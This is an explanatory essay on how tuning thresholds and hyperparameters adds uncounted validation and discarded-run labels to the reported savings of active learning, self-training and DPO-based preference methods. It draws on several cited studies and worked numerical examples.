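# Hidden labeling costs of tuning label-efficient alignment methods

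## Preference labels and the methods that try to save them

Before releasing a language model to the public, developers usually train it to give responses that people prefer. This training uses preference labels, which are judgments of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Labels from people are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have borrowed two older ideas from machine learning that are meant to reduce the number needed. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples are worth labeling. In semi-supervised learning, a model trains on a few labeled examples together with many unlabeled ones. Both depend on numerical settings, especially thresholds, which researchers usually choose by trying several values and comparing the results on labeled data. A claim of equal quality from half the labels may therefore be true of the final training run but omit the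 labels used to choose the settings.

### From one judgment to a trained model

In *Lecture 8* of a course on training models from human feedback, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One model answers in rhyming couplets, and another writes a looser poem about a fish whose three-second memory makes every lap of the bowl feel new. Neither poem is correct or incorrect. A labeler who picks the couplets produces one preference label, which consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. The label doesn't measure how good either poem is in itself. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and sometimes both are wrong.

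A reward model turns many such judgments into a score. It is a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. Nobody can observe the right number directly, so training goes through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts a difference in scores into a probability of winning:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma(g) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}, \qquad g = r(x,a) - r(x,b)$$

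Here $a$ is the preferred response, $b$ is the rejected one, and $g$ is the gap between their scores. If the network scores the couplets at 1.2 and the looser poem at 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the formula gives the couplets a 69% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the network to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\log P$. This pair adds 0.37 to the loss if the labeler chose the couplets and 1.17 if the labeler chose the other poem. Adding ten points to both scores would change nothing, because the loss depends only on the gap.

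In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers next adjust the language model itself (the "policy") so that its responses earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. For any reward function, the best policy under that penalty has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale. Solving this for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

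$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(h_i(a_i) - h_i(b_i)\big), \qquad h_i(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y\mid x_i)}$$

The sum runs over $N$ preference labels, where label $i$ consists of a prompt $x_i$, a preferred response $a_i$ and a rejected response $b_i$. The model in training has parameters $\theta$ and gives response $y$ probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x_i)$, and $\pi_0$ is the frozen starting model. The function $h_i(y)$ acts as the reward, $\sigma$ is the same function as in Bradley-Terry, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from $\pi_0$. Minimizing the loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

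$\beta$ is a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer fixes before training, like the learning rate or the number of epochs (passes through the data). The preference-tuning runs in *Balancing the Budget* (2025), for instance, use a $\beta$ of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.000005 and two epochs.

A reward model or a DPO-trained policy can estimate the probability that one response in an unlabeled pair would be preferred to the other. Label-saving methods use that probability, or an estimate of how reliable it is.

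### Active learning

Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, describe the standard loop, which predates language models by decades:

1. Label a small starting set (the seed labels) and keep a large pool of unlabeled examples.
2. Train a model on the labeled set.
3. Score the pool with a query strategy. A common one favors examples on which the model's prediction is least certain.
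4. Send a batch of the top-scoring examples to a labeler, and move them into the labeled set.
5. Retrain, and repeat until the money runs out or some stopping rule applies.

Preference data also requires generating responses and choosing which two to compare. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a pool of 30 open-weight language models writes candidate responses to each prompt. An ensemble of small networks on one shared, frozen model then scores every candidate. The average score serves as the reward estimate, and the spread between the networks' scores serves as its uncertainty. A selection rule picks one pair of candidates per prompt, and a judge compares them. The ensemble retrains on everything collected so far before the next batch of prompts arrives. Several of the selection rules use an upper and a lower bound on each reward. These bounds lie above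 and below the average by a fixed multiple of the spread, and that multiple is another hyperparameter.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) presents an algorithm that takes the response pairs as given and requests a label only when its uncertainty about a pair exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at zero, the theoretical version of the algorithm queries every pair and saves no labels. The practical version, built on DPO, still trains on the pairs below the threshold, using the model's own prediction in place of the missing label.

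### Self-training

A label that the model assigns to an unlabeled example and then trains on is a pseudo-label, and training on one's own pseudo-labels is self-training, the form of semi-supervised learning that matters most here. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, apply it to reward models as follows:

1. Train a reward model on the small labeled set.
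2. For each unlabeled pair, take the response that the model favors as the pseudo-label.
3. Keep the pair only if the model's probability for that response reaches a threshold, 0.8 in their experiments.
4. Retrain on the original labels plus the pairs that passed, and go back to step 2 for a preset number of rounds.

The filter is necessary because, as He and colleagues note, the final model would perform no better than the one that produced the pseudo-labels if all of them went back into training. Each round rebuilds the training set from the original labels, so a pair that fails the filter in one round can pass in a later one, after the model has changed.

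Other methods apply the cut-off to the reward itself. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) labels unpaired responses as winners if their reward is above a threshold and losers if it is below. A theorem in the paper guarantees, with high probability, that some threshold separates the two groups, provided the model has already learned to tell good from bad responses by a sufficient margin. The theorem does not give the threshold's value, which still has to come from data.

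### Five pairs and two thresholds

An invented example shows how much these numbers matter. A model scores five unlabeled pairs, and the probability it assigns to the response it favors is 0.97 on pair A, 0.88 on B, 0.79 on C, 0.66 on D and 0.54 on E. The developer buys a label for any pair below a query threshold, pseudo-labels any pair at or above a confidence threshold, and drops the rest.

| Query below | Pseudo-label from | A (0.97) | B (0.88) | C (0.79) | D (0.66) | E (0.54) | Labels bought |
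|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | pseudo | pseudo | drop | drop | buy | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | pseudo | pseudo | drop | buy | buy | 2 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | pseudo | drop | drop | buy | buy | 2 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | pseudo | pseudo | buy | buy | buy | 3 |

Moving the query threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 doubles the number of labels people must provide. If the five pairs were representative of a pool of 60,000, the move would add 12,000 labels. The confidence threshold doesn't directly add any labels, but it determines what the model learns. If the model is wrong about B, a threshold of 0.80 lets the mistake into the training set, while 0.90 keeps it out. If the model is right about B, the stricter threshold discards a good example. The developer cannot tell which is the case from the model's probabilities, because their reliability is what is in question. Somebody has to label B, or enough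 pairs like it, to find out.

### Three uses for a label

Developers use training labels to fit the model, validation labels to choose hyperparameters, when to stop training, or which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) to keep, and test labels only to measure the finished model. These categories depend entirely on how the labels are used. A developer who trains one model for each row of the table, scores all four on the test set and keeps the best is using the test labels as validation labels. The best model's score will tend to be too high, because the highest of four noisy measurements is partly luck.

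Validation can use the most expensive labels in a project. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a pipeline whose first stage trains a reward model on "silver" labels from language models. Human annotators supply "gold" labels, and the pipeline selects checkpoints by their accuracy on these. It also uses the gold labels to find the model's errors and to give the AI labelers worked examples. A count of that reward model's training labels would therefore leave out all the human labels.

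Academic experiments on active learning tend to hide this cost. Gonsior and colleagues define such an experiment as a simulation on a fully labeled dataset. The researcher splits the data into training and test sets, keeps a starting set from the training data, hides the remaining training labels and reveals them as the algorithm selects examples. The definition includes no validation set. Repeating the simulation also requires no new labeling, because a second run with another threshold can reveal different labels from the same dataset. A developer who starts with an unlabeled pool would have to collect those additional labels.

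### What a label costs, and who gives it

Label prices vary widely with the task. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts one human preference label at about a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and a judgment from a frontier AI model at less than a cent. Liu and colleagues report a lower price for their human labels, between 10 and 70 cents per pair. Their team of fewer than 20 annotators took ten seconds to five minutes per pair and labeled about 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. Harder material takes longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators spent 419 seconds, about seven minutes, simply choosing between two long responses to a deliberately challenging prompt.

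Computing time is cheap compared with labeling, at least for small models. *Balancing the Budget* reports fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a graphics processor that rents for $1.75 an hour. That is roughly two hundredths of a cent per example (the paper prints an even lower figure, which does not follow from its own inputs). The paper's low-end price for a human label is 50 cents, which would pay for training on nearly 3,000 examples. So a trial run is a minor expense unless it needs new labels.

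Much of the research on reducing human labeling uses few human labels and often relies on the UltraFeedback dataset. For each of 63,967 prompts, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected responses from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then scored the four responses together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The paper's own comparison of datasets lists the annotator as "AI". *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains that the common "binarized" version forms preference pairs by taking the response with the highest overall score as the preferred one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one.

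Later researchers do not always keep this in mind. He and colleagues begin with the cost of human annotation, then use a mixture of eight datasets, including UltraFeedback, and call the labels ground truth. Ji and colleagues describe the 62,000 pairs used to train the open model Zephyr as human preference data, whereas Melikidze and colleagues list Zephyr among the models trained on synthetic data with a judge's scores. Melikidze and colleagues say openly that they substituted a large language model for human annotators to keep their own experiments scalable and reproducible.

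An AI judge is an acceptable stand-in for human labelers, and the hidden cost may be trivial for a developer who will use one in production. At under a cent each, 10,000 extra AI labels cost less than $100, compared with $10,000 or more for human labels at Lambert's price. But using an AI judge makes these experiments weaker evidence about human labeling. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data is the reverse. Liu and colleagues had people relabel the gold pairs without AI tools, and the new labels matched the originals on 81% of the objective pairs and 76% of the subjective ones. A threshold that suits a consistent machine judge may not suit labelers like these, and a developer who wants to check will need human labels.

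The labels used to set the threshold belong in a full label count, whether or not the final model trains on them. In a simulation, these labels already exist, but a developer who starts with an unlabeled pool and a fixed budget has to spend part of that budget on them.

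## What a full count of labels includes

Counting those labels toward the same budget is an old proposal. Ali, Caruana and Kapoor (2014), in *Active Learning with Model Selection*, observed that most active learning algorithms train one model with one predefined set of hyperparameters, although developers usually don't know which hyperparameters will suit a new problem. By the time a bad choice becomes obvious, the labeling budget is gone. Their algorithm trains several candidate models in parallel. Each new label from the shared budget goes either to an example that should improve the candidates or to a random example used to compare them. Across six small classification problems, about a third of the labels went to comparing the candidates.

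### Reported saving and full saving

The full label count is $n+V+D$, where $n$ is the number of training labels in the final run, $V$ is the number of validation labels, and $D$ is the number of discarded-run labels. Discarded-run labels are those the developer bought while trying settings that were later rejected, and that the final run doesn't use. Each label counts once, even if it is used for both validation and training the final model.

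Ordinary training has no $D$ because every candidate setting can train on the same labeled set. In active learning, changing the threshold changes which examples get labeled. To find out which query method or configuration works best on a new dataset, a developer would have to label a separate sequence of examples for each one, which defeats the purpose of active learning. *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (Lüth, Bungert and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "AL validation paradox".

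Studies usually report a saving in training labels alone. The full saving uses the full count on both sides:

$$S_{\text{reported}} = 1-\frac{n_m}{n_b}, \qquad S_{\text{full}} = 1-\frac{n_m+V_m+D_m}{n_b+V_b+D_b}$$

The subscript $m$ stands for the label-saving method and $b$ for a baseline that reaches the same quality, typically by training on a random sample. In an invented example, the method needs 3,000 training labels and the baseline needs 5,000. Choosing the method's settings takes another 1,000 labels for validation and 500 for runs that are discarded.

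| What the count includes | Method | Baseline | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels only | 3,000 | 5,000 | 40% |
| All labels, if the baseline needs no validation labels | 4,500 | 5,000 | 10% |
| All labels, if the baseline needs 1,000 validation labels | 4,500 | 6,000 | 25% |
| As in the row above, with tuning spread over ten tasks | 3,150 | 5,100 | 38% |

A fair count also includes the labels used to tune the baseline, because training on a random sample still requires choosing a learning rate and a stopping point. If the method and the baseline each needed 1,000 validation labels and nothing else, the developer would still save 2,000 labels, although the percentage saved would drop to 33% because both totals grew. The number saved falls only when the method needs more hidden labels than the baseline, and in this example the saving disappears once it needs 2,000 more.

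The last row spreads the tuning labels over ten tasks of the same size. A developer who tunes once and reuses the settings on all ten needs a tenth as many tuning labels per task, which restores nearly all of the reported saving. This assumes the settings work equally well on every task. If half the tasks needed fresh tuning, the saving would be about 32%.

### The argument for a hidden cost

The claim that a reported saving hides a labeling cost rests on four premises:

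1. The method's performance depends on the setting.
2. Somebody used labels to choose the setting.
3. The reported count leaves those labels out.
4. A user with a new task would have to buy such labels again.

If any of these premises is false for a method, the hidden labeling cost is zero or close to it, so readers can check each premise when assessing a particular study.

DPO's performance can depend heavily on its settings. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 language models of five sizes with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations were about 295 Elo points apart, a gap at which the better model would win about 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's whole improvement over the starting model was 176 points, and the worst combinations left the model below its starting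 level. These are the extremes of a grid, and a developer who begins with a sensible default will probably lose less. Other methods depend little on their settings. In *Geometric Consistency Based Label-Free Validation for Checkpoint Selection in Audio Active Learning*, Zhang and Virtanen (2026) propose a checkpoint selection method with one hyperparameter and report that its value makes little practical difference. A developer can set such a hyperparameter without using any labels.

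Even a sensitive setting can be chosen without additional labels. Zhang and Virtanen's rule picks the checkpoint that fits the labeled examples well and whose predictions on the unlabeled pool agree with those of two simple classifiers. Its results were on average within 0.02 percentage points of those obtained with an additional validation set of 400 to 1,147 labels, so $V$ can be zero for that choice. $V$ can also be very small. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) describes a method for grouping responses of similar quality and reports choosing the method's two hyperparameters with a validation set of 13 handwritten prompts.

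Researchers on few-shot learning, which trains on a handful of examples, have argued over this premise. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) criticizes earlier studies for choosing prompts and hyperparameters with large held-out sets. ADAPET, a leading method, performed 2% to 10% worse across eight tasks when its hyperparameters were chosen using only the few examples available. Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, replied that their method, PET, performs strongly without any held-out set if the user configures it correctly, largely because it can handle several prompts at once. Their reply shows that the premise doesn't hold for every method, although somebody first had to learn which configuration was correct.

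Readers often can't tell whether a reported count omits the labels used for tuning. Lüth and colleagues found that most active learning studies don't explain how they chose their hyperparameters or mention a validation split. *Train Smarter, Not Harder* (2026) does report the size of its validation sets, which have 477 to 1,596 labels, alongside a training budget of 1,000 labels. In a 2026 competition on finding animal sounds in recordings, entrants' algorithms could request 500 labels per dataset, while the validation splits held between 684 and 7,327 labeled segments. The organizers acknowledge that the format assumes an existing validation set and excludes it from the budget (McEwen, Kurinchi-Vendhan and colleagues, *BioDCASE*, 2026).

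Some researchers count validation labels. Zhang and Virtanen, following Ali and colleagues, gave every competing method the same total number of labels, including those used for validation. *PowerEvaluationBALD* (2021) considers but rejects holding back a labeled set, because those labels would have to count as acquired and would severely handicap the method in comparisons. It uses the model's own predictions on the unlabeled pool instead.

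A recount can also overstate how many labels a method needs, because the study's validation set may be larger than necessary. *ε-Seg++* (2026), which outlines structures in electron microscope images, compares checkpoints chosen with validation sets of different sizes. With 20,000 training annotations, the checkpoint chosen using all 98,000 validation annotations scored 0.817, and the one chosen using 5,000 of them scored 0.830, where 1 is perfect overlap with the true outlines. The method in *Train Smarter, Not Harder* uses validation accuracy to decide when to switch from one way of training to another. As few as 25 labels were enough for that decision, although early stopping still relied on the full set. A count of the validation labels a study used is therefore the number needed to repeat its procedure, and a more careful developer might need fewer.

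Settings tuned on one dataset may not suit the next user's data. Mahadik and colleagues repeated nine of their combinations on a different preference dataset, UltraFeedback. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the combination that was best on the original data was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback. For the smallest model, the same combination was best on both datasets. They used two datasets, one family of models and one training run per combination, which is enough to show that settings can fail to transfer but not how often they do.

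There is also good evidence of successful transfer to new tasks. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reports applying a method called T-Few, unchanged, to RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical text classification tasks. Each task came with 50 training examples, no validation set and no public test labels. T-Few reached 75.8% accuracy, against 73.5% for the human baseline. A user with one of these tasks needed only 50 labels beyond any used to design T-Few. The animal-sound competition can't show whether active learning methods transfer to new datasets, because its final test used new segments from the same datasets that entrants had during development. Its organizers suggest freezing each entry's complete configuration in future and running it unchanged on recordings from a new source.

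### Borrowed, reused and test labels

It is unclear whether some labels belong in the count. A useful test is whether a developer with a new task and an unlabeled pool would have to buy them to get the same result.

To tune DPO, Mahadik and colleagues compared settings on 11 public benchmarks, four of which rely on AI judges. A developer building a general chat assistant could do the same without buying any human labels, so $V$ would be zero. If the model will instead summarize hospital records, the developer has no such benchmark and would have to pay for an equivalent.

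Even for the chat assistant, the benchmark has to measure the right thing. At 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate on benchmarks with fixed answers was five times the best rate on chat benchmarks. Held-out preference labels were also a poor guide to the best setting. On average, the setting with the lowest DPO loss on those labels performed roughly halfway between the best and worst settings. This affects the size of $V$, because one set of held-out preference labels can serve every candidate setting, but if developers have to judge each trained model's responses, they need new judgments for every candidate.

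Defaults inherited from another team are simpler to account for. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) takes its DPO settings from the published recipe for the OLMo-3 model. The OLMo team had already used its labels to tune those settings, so they add nothing to a later user's count. If the defaults suit the new data badly, readers can see the damage in the reported results.

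An inherited search range still has to be searched, unlike an inherited value. *Pre-DPO* (2025) draws on earlier work for its ranges, then tries seven values of $\beta$ for DPO and four learning rates for each of the two best, or 15 settings in all. Any labels that helped choose among the 15 belong in $V$. A comparison warrants caution when researchers tune their own method's threshold but leave the baseline at an inherited default. All the validation labels then count toward the method's total, and part of its advantage may come from the tuning.

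Developers can also reduce $D$ by caching labels and reusing them between runs. Suppose the developer in the table tried three thresholds and each run requested 3,000 labels. If 2,750 of those requests were the same in all three runs and the other 250 were unique to each run, the two losing runs account for the 500 discarded-run labels in the table. If the three runs had shared no requests, $D$ would be 6,000 and the method's full count 10,000, twice the baseline's 5,000. For preference data, the overlap depends on where the responses come from. When each run's model writes its own responses, the response pairs differ between runs, so a cached label from one run is of little use in another, even for the same prompt.

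The full count excludes test labels used only to report a result in a paper. *Active Testing* (2021) reasonably objects that researchers can use enormous test sets because the labels already exist, but anyone who finds labels expensive enough to choose training examples carefully can't waste test labels either. A company does need to know how good its model is before releasing it, but this is true whichever training method it used. Test labels therefore add about the same number to each method's count and leave the number of labels saved unchanged.

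### Computing time and flattering scores

Tuning also takes computing time, which can be substantial even when labels cost nothing. Mahadik and colleagues used AI judges to compare responses, and their work took 11,849 hours on H100 graphics processors, 8,454 for training and 3,395 for evaluation. In a small project with human labelers, computing costs less than labeling. Combining the two costs into one figure would hide the labeling cost, which label-efficient methods are supposed to reduce.

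People usually object to tuning on the test set for a different reason, which is that it inflates the winning score. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured this inflation in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five image, signal and text benchmarks. In each run they drew 30 random settings, picked one winner by validation score and another by test score, and compared the two on the test set. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, the two winners scored the same in 48% of runs, nearly always because they were the same model. In 20 of the 24 combinations of benchmark and model design in their main analysis, the average gap was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Tuning on the test set did inflate scores, but it hardly changed the ranking of the models.

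This is reassuring about the scores but doesn't change the number of labels used. A team that tunes on its 1,000 test labels gets a slightly inflated score and has used those labels for validation as well. Buying a separate validation set of the same size removes the bias but adds 1,000 labels to the total. A study that tunes on separate validation data can therefore have a higher hidden labeling cost than one that tunes on its test set.

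### A budget in two parts

The most systematic evidence on how often researchers leave validation labels out of their budgets comes from wildlife monitoring, where labeling requires scarce experts who can recognize a species from a photograph or a call. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (McEwen, Zhang and Stowell, 2026) reviews 164 studies of active learning and machine learning in this field. It defines the total budget as $B = B_{\text{train}} + B_{\text{val}}$ and calls a study "budget-complete" only if it accounts for both parts. "Few if any" of the studies meet that standard. Validation data usually came with the benchmark, and researchers almost never counted the cost of labeling it.

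Seven studies reported how much they reduced labeling relative to random sampling, and the average reduction was 64%. If a method cut training labels from 1,000 to 360, but both it and random sampling also needed 300 validation labels, it would still save 640 labels, which is 49% of the full count. The review doesn't recalculate the seven figures to include validation labels, so it shows that the omission is common but doesn't show how much it changes the reported savings. The review is also not fully independent of the other recent work on animal and audio recordings, because Shiqi Zhang is an author of the review, the competition paper and the study of checkpoint selection.

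McEwen and colleagues recommend that monitoring programs budget separately for training and validation labels and publish the split. An algorithm chooses the training examples, while the validation examples are a representative sample of the data the model will be used on. Their $B_{\text{val}}$ is broader than $V$ because it includes the labels used to evaluate the finished model. An ecologist who estimates a bird population from a model's detections needs to know the model's error rate, whether or not the work is published. McEwen and colleagues' budget has no separate entry for discarded runs.

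Validation needs its own labels because actively chosen ones are a poor sample for it. An algorithm that requests labels where the model is least certain collects hard cases, so the error rate on them is higher than on the data as a whole, and a threshold that works for them may be wrong for other examples. Statisticians can correct for this by weighting each example according to its probability of selection. But many query strategies just take the top-scoring examples, so there is no such probability to use in the weighting.

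In the earlier example with five response pairs, a developer with a query threshold of 0.70 buys labels only for D and E. Those labels can't show whether the model is right about confident pairs like B, so the developer needs extra labels that the query strategy would never select to set the confidence threshold.

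## What realistic tests of semi-supervised learning found

Image classification researchers rarely had to buy such extra labels, because their benchmarks came with large labeled validation sets. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues at Google Brain (2018) argued that this made the usual experiments a poor guide for anyone who is actually short of labels. In those experiments, as in simulations of active learning, researchers hide most of the training labels in a fully labeled dataset, then compare a semi-supervised method with a baseline trained only on the remaining labels. Oliver and colleagues kept this basic design but changed how they chose the networks, baselines and settings.

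### One network, equally tuned

Earlier studies had used different networks and training procedures, so nobody could tell how much of a gain came from the unlabeled images. Oliver and colleagues ran every method on the same network, a common design called a Wide ResNet. They ran 1,000 trials of automated hyperparameter search for each semi-supervised method and for the supervised baseline. They then simplified the best settings by hand so that most were the same for all methods. The final confidence threshold for pseudo-labeling was 0.95.

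The researchers used two standard datasets. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, of which they kept 4,000 labeled and 41,000 unlabeled images. SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits, of which they kept 1,000 labeled and 64,932 unlabeled images.

| Method | Use of unlabeled images | CIFAR-10 error | SVHN error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | None | 20.26% | 12.83% |
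| Pseudo-labeling | Trains on its own confident predictions | 17.78% | 7.62% |
| Π-Model | Penalizes different predictions for randomly altered copies of an image | 16.37% | 7.19% |
| Mean Teacher | Matches the predictions of a running average of its earlier versions | 15.87% | 5.65% |
| Virtual adversarial training (VAT) | Penalizes changes in prediction under a tiny, worst-case alteration | 13.86% | 5.63% |
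| VAT with entropy minimization | Also rewards confident predictions | 13.13% | 5.35% |

Every method beat the baseline, but by less than most earlier papers had reported. Samuli Laine and Timo Aila had reported that the Π-Model cut error on CIFAR-10 from 34.85% to 12.36%, a drop of 22.5 percentage points. Oliver and colleagues measured a drop from 20.26% to 16.37%, or 3.9 points.

Equal tuning doesn't explain the whole difference. The baseline was 14.6 points better than in the earlier paper, but the Π-Model was also 4 points worse, perhaps because the shared network had only about half as many parameters. Still, the earlier paper's baseline looks weak. Its error was 34.85%, while another team had reported 20.66% for what was supposedly the same model. One earlier study had also reported a more modest improvement from the Π-Model, of only 2.3 points.

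Oliver and colleagues also trained a larger network on 4,000 labeled images and no unlabeled ones, using strong regularization (techniques that keep a model from memorizing its training data). It reached 13.4% error, almost the same as the best semi-supervised result. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because the networks differ, but it shows that the choice of network can matter as much as the choice of semi-supervised method.

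### Borrowed labels and unrelated images

Someone with few labels can also start from a model already trained on a similar task. Oliver and colleagues trained their network on ImageNet, a public collection of over a million labeled photographs, and then fine-tuned it on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels. They tuned no settings for this procedure, yet the error was 12.09%, lower than that of any semi-supervised method on the same network. Because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 share many kinds of objects, they repeated the experiment without 252 similar ImageNet classes, and the error rose only to 12.91%. However, they couldn't get convincing results with this approach on SVHN, whose images of house numbers look nothing like ImageNet's photographs.

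ImageNet's labels add nothing to a new user's full label count, so transfer learning is a strong alternative to semi-supervised learning wherever a related labeled dataset exists.

In the standard experiments, the unlabeled images also always belong to the same classes as the labeled ones. To test what happens when they don't, Oliver and colleagues trained models to tell six kinds of animal apart, with 400 labels for each. The unlabeled images came from four classes, and they varied how many of those four were among the six animals. When the overlap was low, adding unlabeled images could make a model perform worse than one trained on the labeled images alone.

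They kept the settings they had found for the ordinary task, and note that retuning might have reduced the harm. But a developer would need validation labels to retune, and even to notice that the unlabeled data was doing harm.

### Seven validation labels for every training label

Many SVHN studies trained on 1,000 labels but kept the dataset's full validation set of about 7,000. Oliver and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to match earlier benchmarks. They used 7,325 validation labels for SVHN and 5,000 for CIFAR-10, for totals of 8,325 and 9,000 including training labels. The supervised baseline had the same validation labels, so these labels don't bias the comparison between methods. But hardly anyone with 8,325 labels would train on only 1,000 of them.

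To find out whether a smaller validation set would do, the researchers took models they had already trained on SVHN with each method and measured their error on validation sets of several sizes, with ten random sets of each size. (The paper describes the ten sets as non-overlapping, but ten sets of 1,000 can't be drawn from 7,325 images without overlap.) They could tell some of the methods apart with 1,000 images, as many as in the training set, but not with 100, which they considered a realistic number. At that size, a method's measured error varied more from one set to another than it differed from the errors of the other methods.

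Simple arithmetic explains why. On the full test set, the semi-supervised methods made between 5.35 and 7.62 mistakes per 100 images. A model with a true error rate of 6% will make between four and eight mistakes on about 71% of random 100-image sets, and will fall outside that range on the rest. The luck of the draw can therefore easily reverse the order of two methods. (For an error estimate within one point of the truth, the paper's own more cautious calculation calls for nearly 20,000 labels.)

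A developer only needs to rank the models correctly, and the ranking could be more stable than the individual error rates. For example, a validation set with many blurry digits would raise every model's error, but the best model might still rank first. Oliver and colleagues checked this by subtracting the Π-Model's error from each other method's error on the same set, which removes the difficulty that all the models share. With small sets, the uncertainty in these differences was still larger than the differences themselves.

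Tuning on 100 labels may still be useful, though. The researchers compared finished models that all worked fairly well, whereas a hyperparameter search usually includes some very bad settings that can be ruled out even with a small validation set. Some wrong choices also do little harm. Choosing Mean Teacher over VAT would have raised the SVHN error by only 0.02 points, although choosing pseudo-labeling over the best method would have raised it by 2.27 points, which means 42% more mistakes. Oliver and colleagues didn't repeat the whole search with a small validation set and measure the winner on the test set, so their results don't show how much error such tuning typically adds.

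### How later studies used the advice

Researchers adopted the advice about shared networks and strong baselines more readily than the advice about validation sets. *Matching Distributions via Optimal Transport for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Taherkhani, Kazemi and colleagues, 2020) lists the 2018 recommendations and uses the same network. It examines small validation sets in an appendix, but its main experiments keep the 7,325 and 5,000 validation labels. Its headline error of 6.06% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels therefore relies on 9,000 labels when the 5,000 used for validation are included.

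In *Deep Semi-supervised Learning for Time Series Classification*, Goschenhofer, Hvingelby and colleagues (2021) applied four semi-supervised methods to sequences of measurements, such as motion sensor readings. They chose a validation set of 1,000 labels, which they describe as rather small for the field. With 50 or 100 training labels, semi-supervised methods clearly beat the baselines on five of six datasets, so the benefit isn't limited to images.

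But the researchers had tuned each model with 500 training labels and the 1,000 validation labels, then reused the settings for training sets of other sizes. Repeating the procedure for a model with 50 training labels would require at least 1,500 labels. The researchers tuned the deep supervised baseline the same way, so the comparison is fair, but the result doesn't show what someone with only 50 labels could achieve.

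Some later benchmarks had a higher ratio of validation labels to training labels than the ones Oliver and colleagues had criticized. In *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that the USB benchmark tuned methods for one medical dataset on 23,640 validation labels, while the training sets had 80 or 400 labels.

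### Tuning on a modest validation set

Huang and colleagues tested whether tuning is worthwhile when the validation set is no larger than the training set. They compared 16 methods on four medical datasets. Three were labeled-only baselines, six were semi-supervised, and seven were self-supervised, which first learn from images without labels and then train a classifier on the labeled ones. Each method had one graphics processor for 25 to 100 hours, depending on the dataset. In that time, a program repeatedly drew random settings, trained a model, and kept the model that did best on the validation set.

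The table gives the gains of two of the semi-supervised methods over the best labeled-only baseline, in points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class). MixMatch, the most reliable of the semi-supervised methods, guesses labels for unlabeled images and trains on blends of images.

| Dataset | Training labels | Validation labels | MixMatch | Pseudo-labeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
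| PathMNIST (colon tissue) | 450 | 450 | +12.4 | +0.6 |
| TissueMNIST (kidney cells) | 400 | 400 | +3.7 | −1.4 |
| AIROGS (glaucoma) | 600 | 600 | +5.7 | −3.2 |
| TMED-2 (heart ultrasound) | 1,660 | 235 | −0.2 | −4.4 |

The test accuracy of all 16 methods rose more or less steadily during the search, and Huang and colleagues conclude that tuning on a realistic validation set can work. Some of that rise is ordinary training, because the measurements start with the first model's first pass through the data.

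Their comparison with borrowed settings is better evidence. For each method, they took the best settings from CIFAR-10 or TissueMNIST and trained on the training and validation labels combined, so both approaches used the same total number of labels. Tuning beat both sets of borrowed settings in 22 of 33 combinations of method and dataset. For the semi-supervised methods alone, it did so in 9 of 16, just over half. Its main advantage was avoiding very poor results. Tuning never lost by more than 7.3 points, while one method with borrowed settings finished 35 points behind its tuned version and another failed to train at all.

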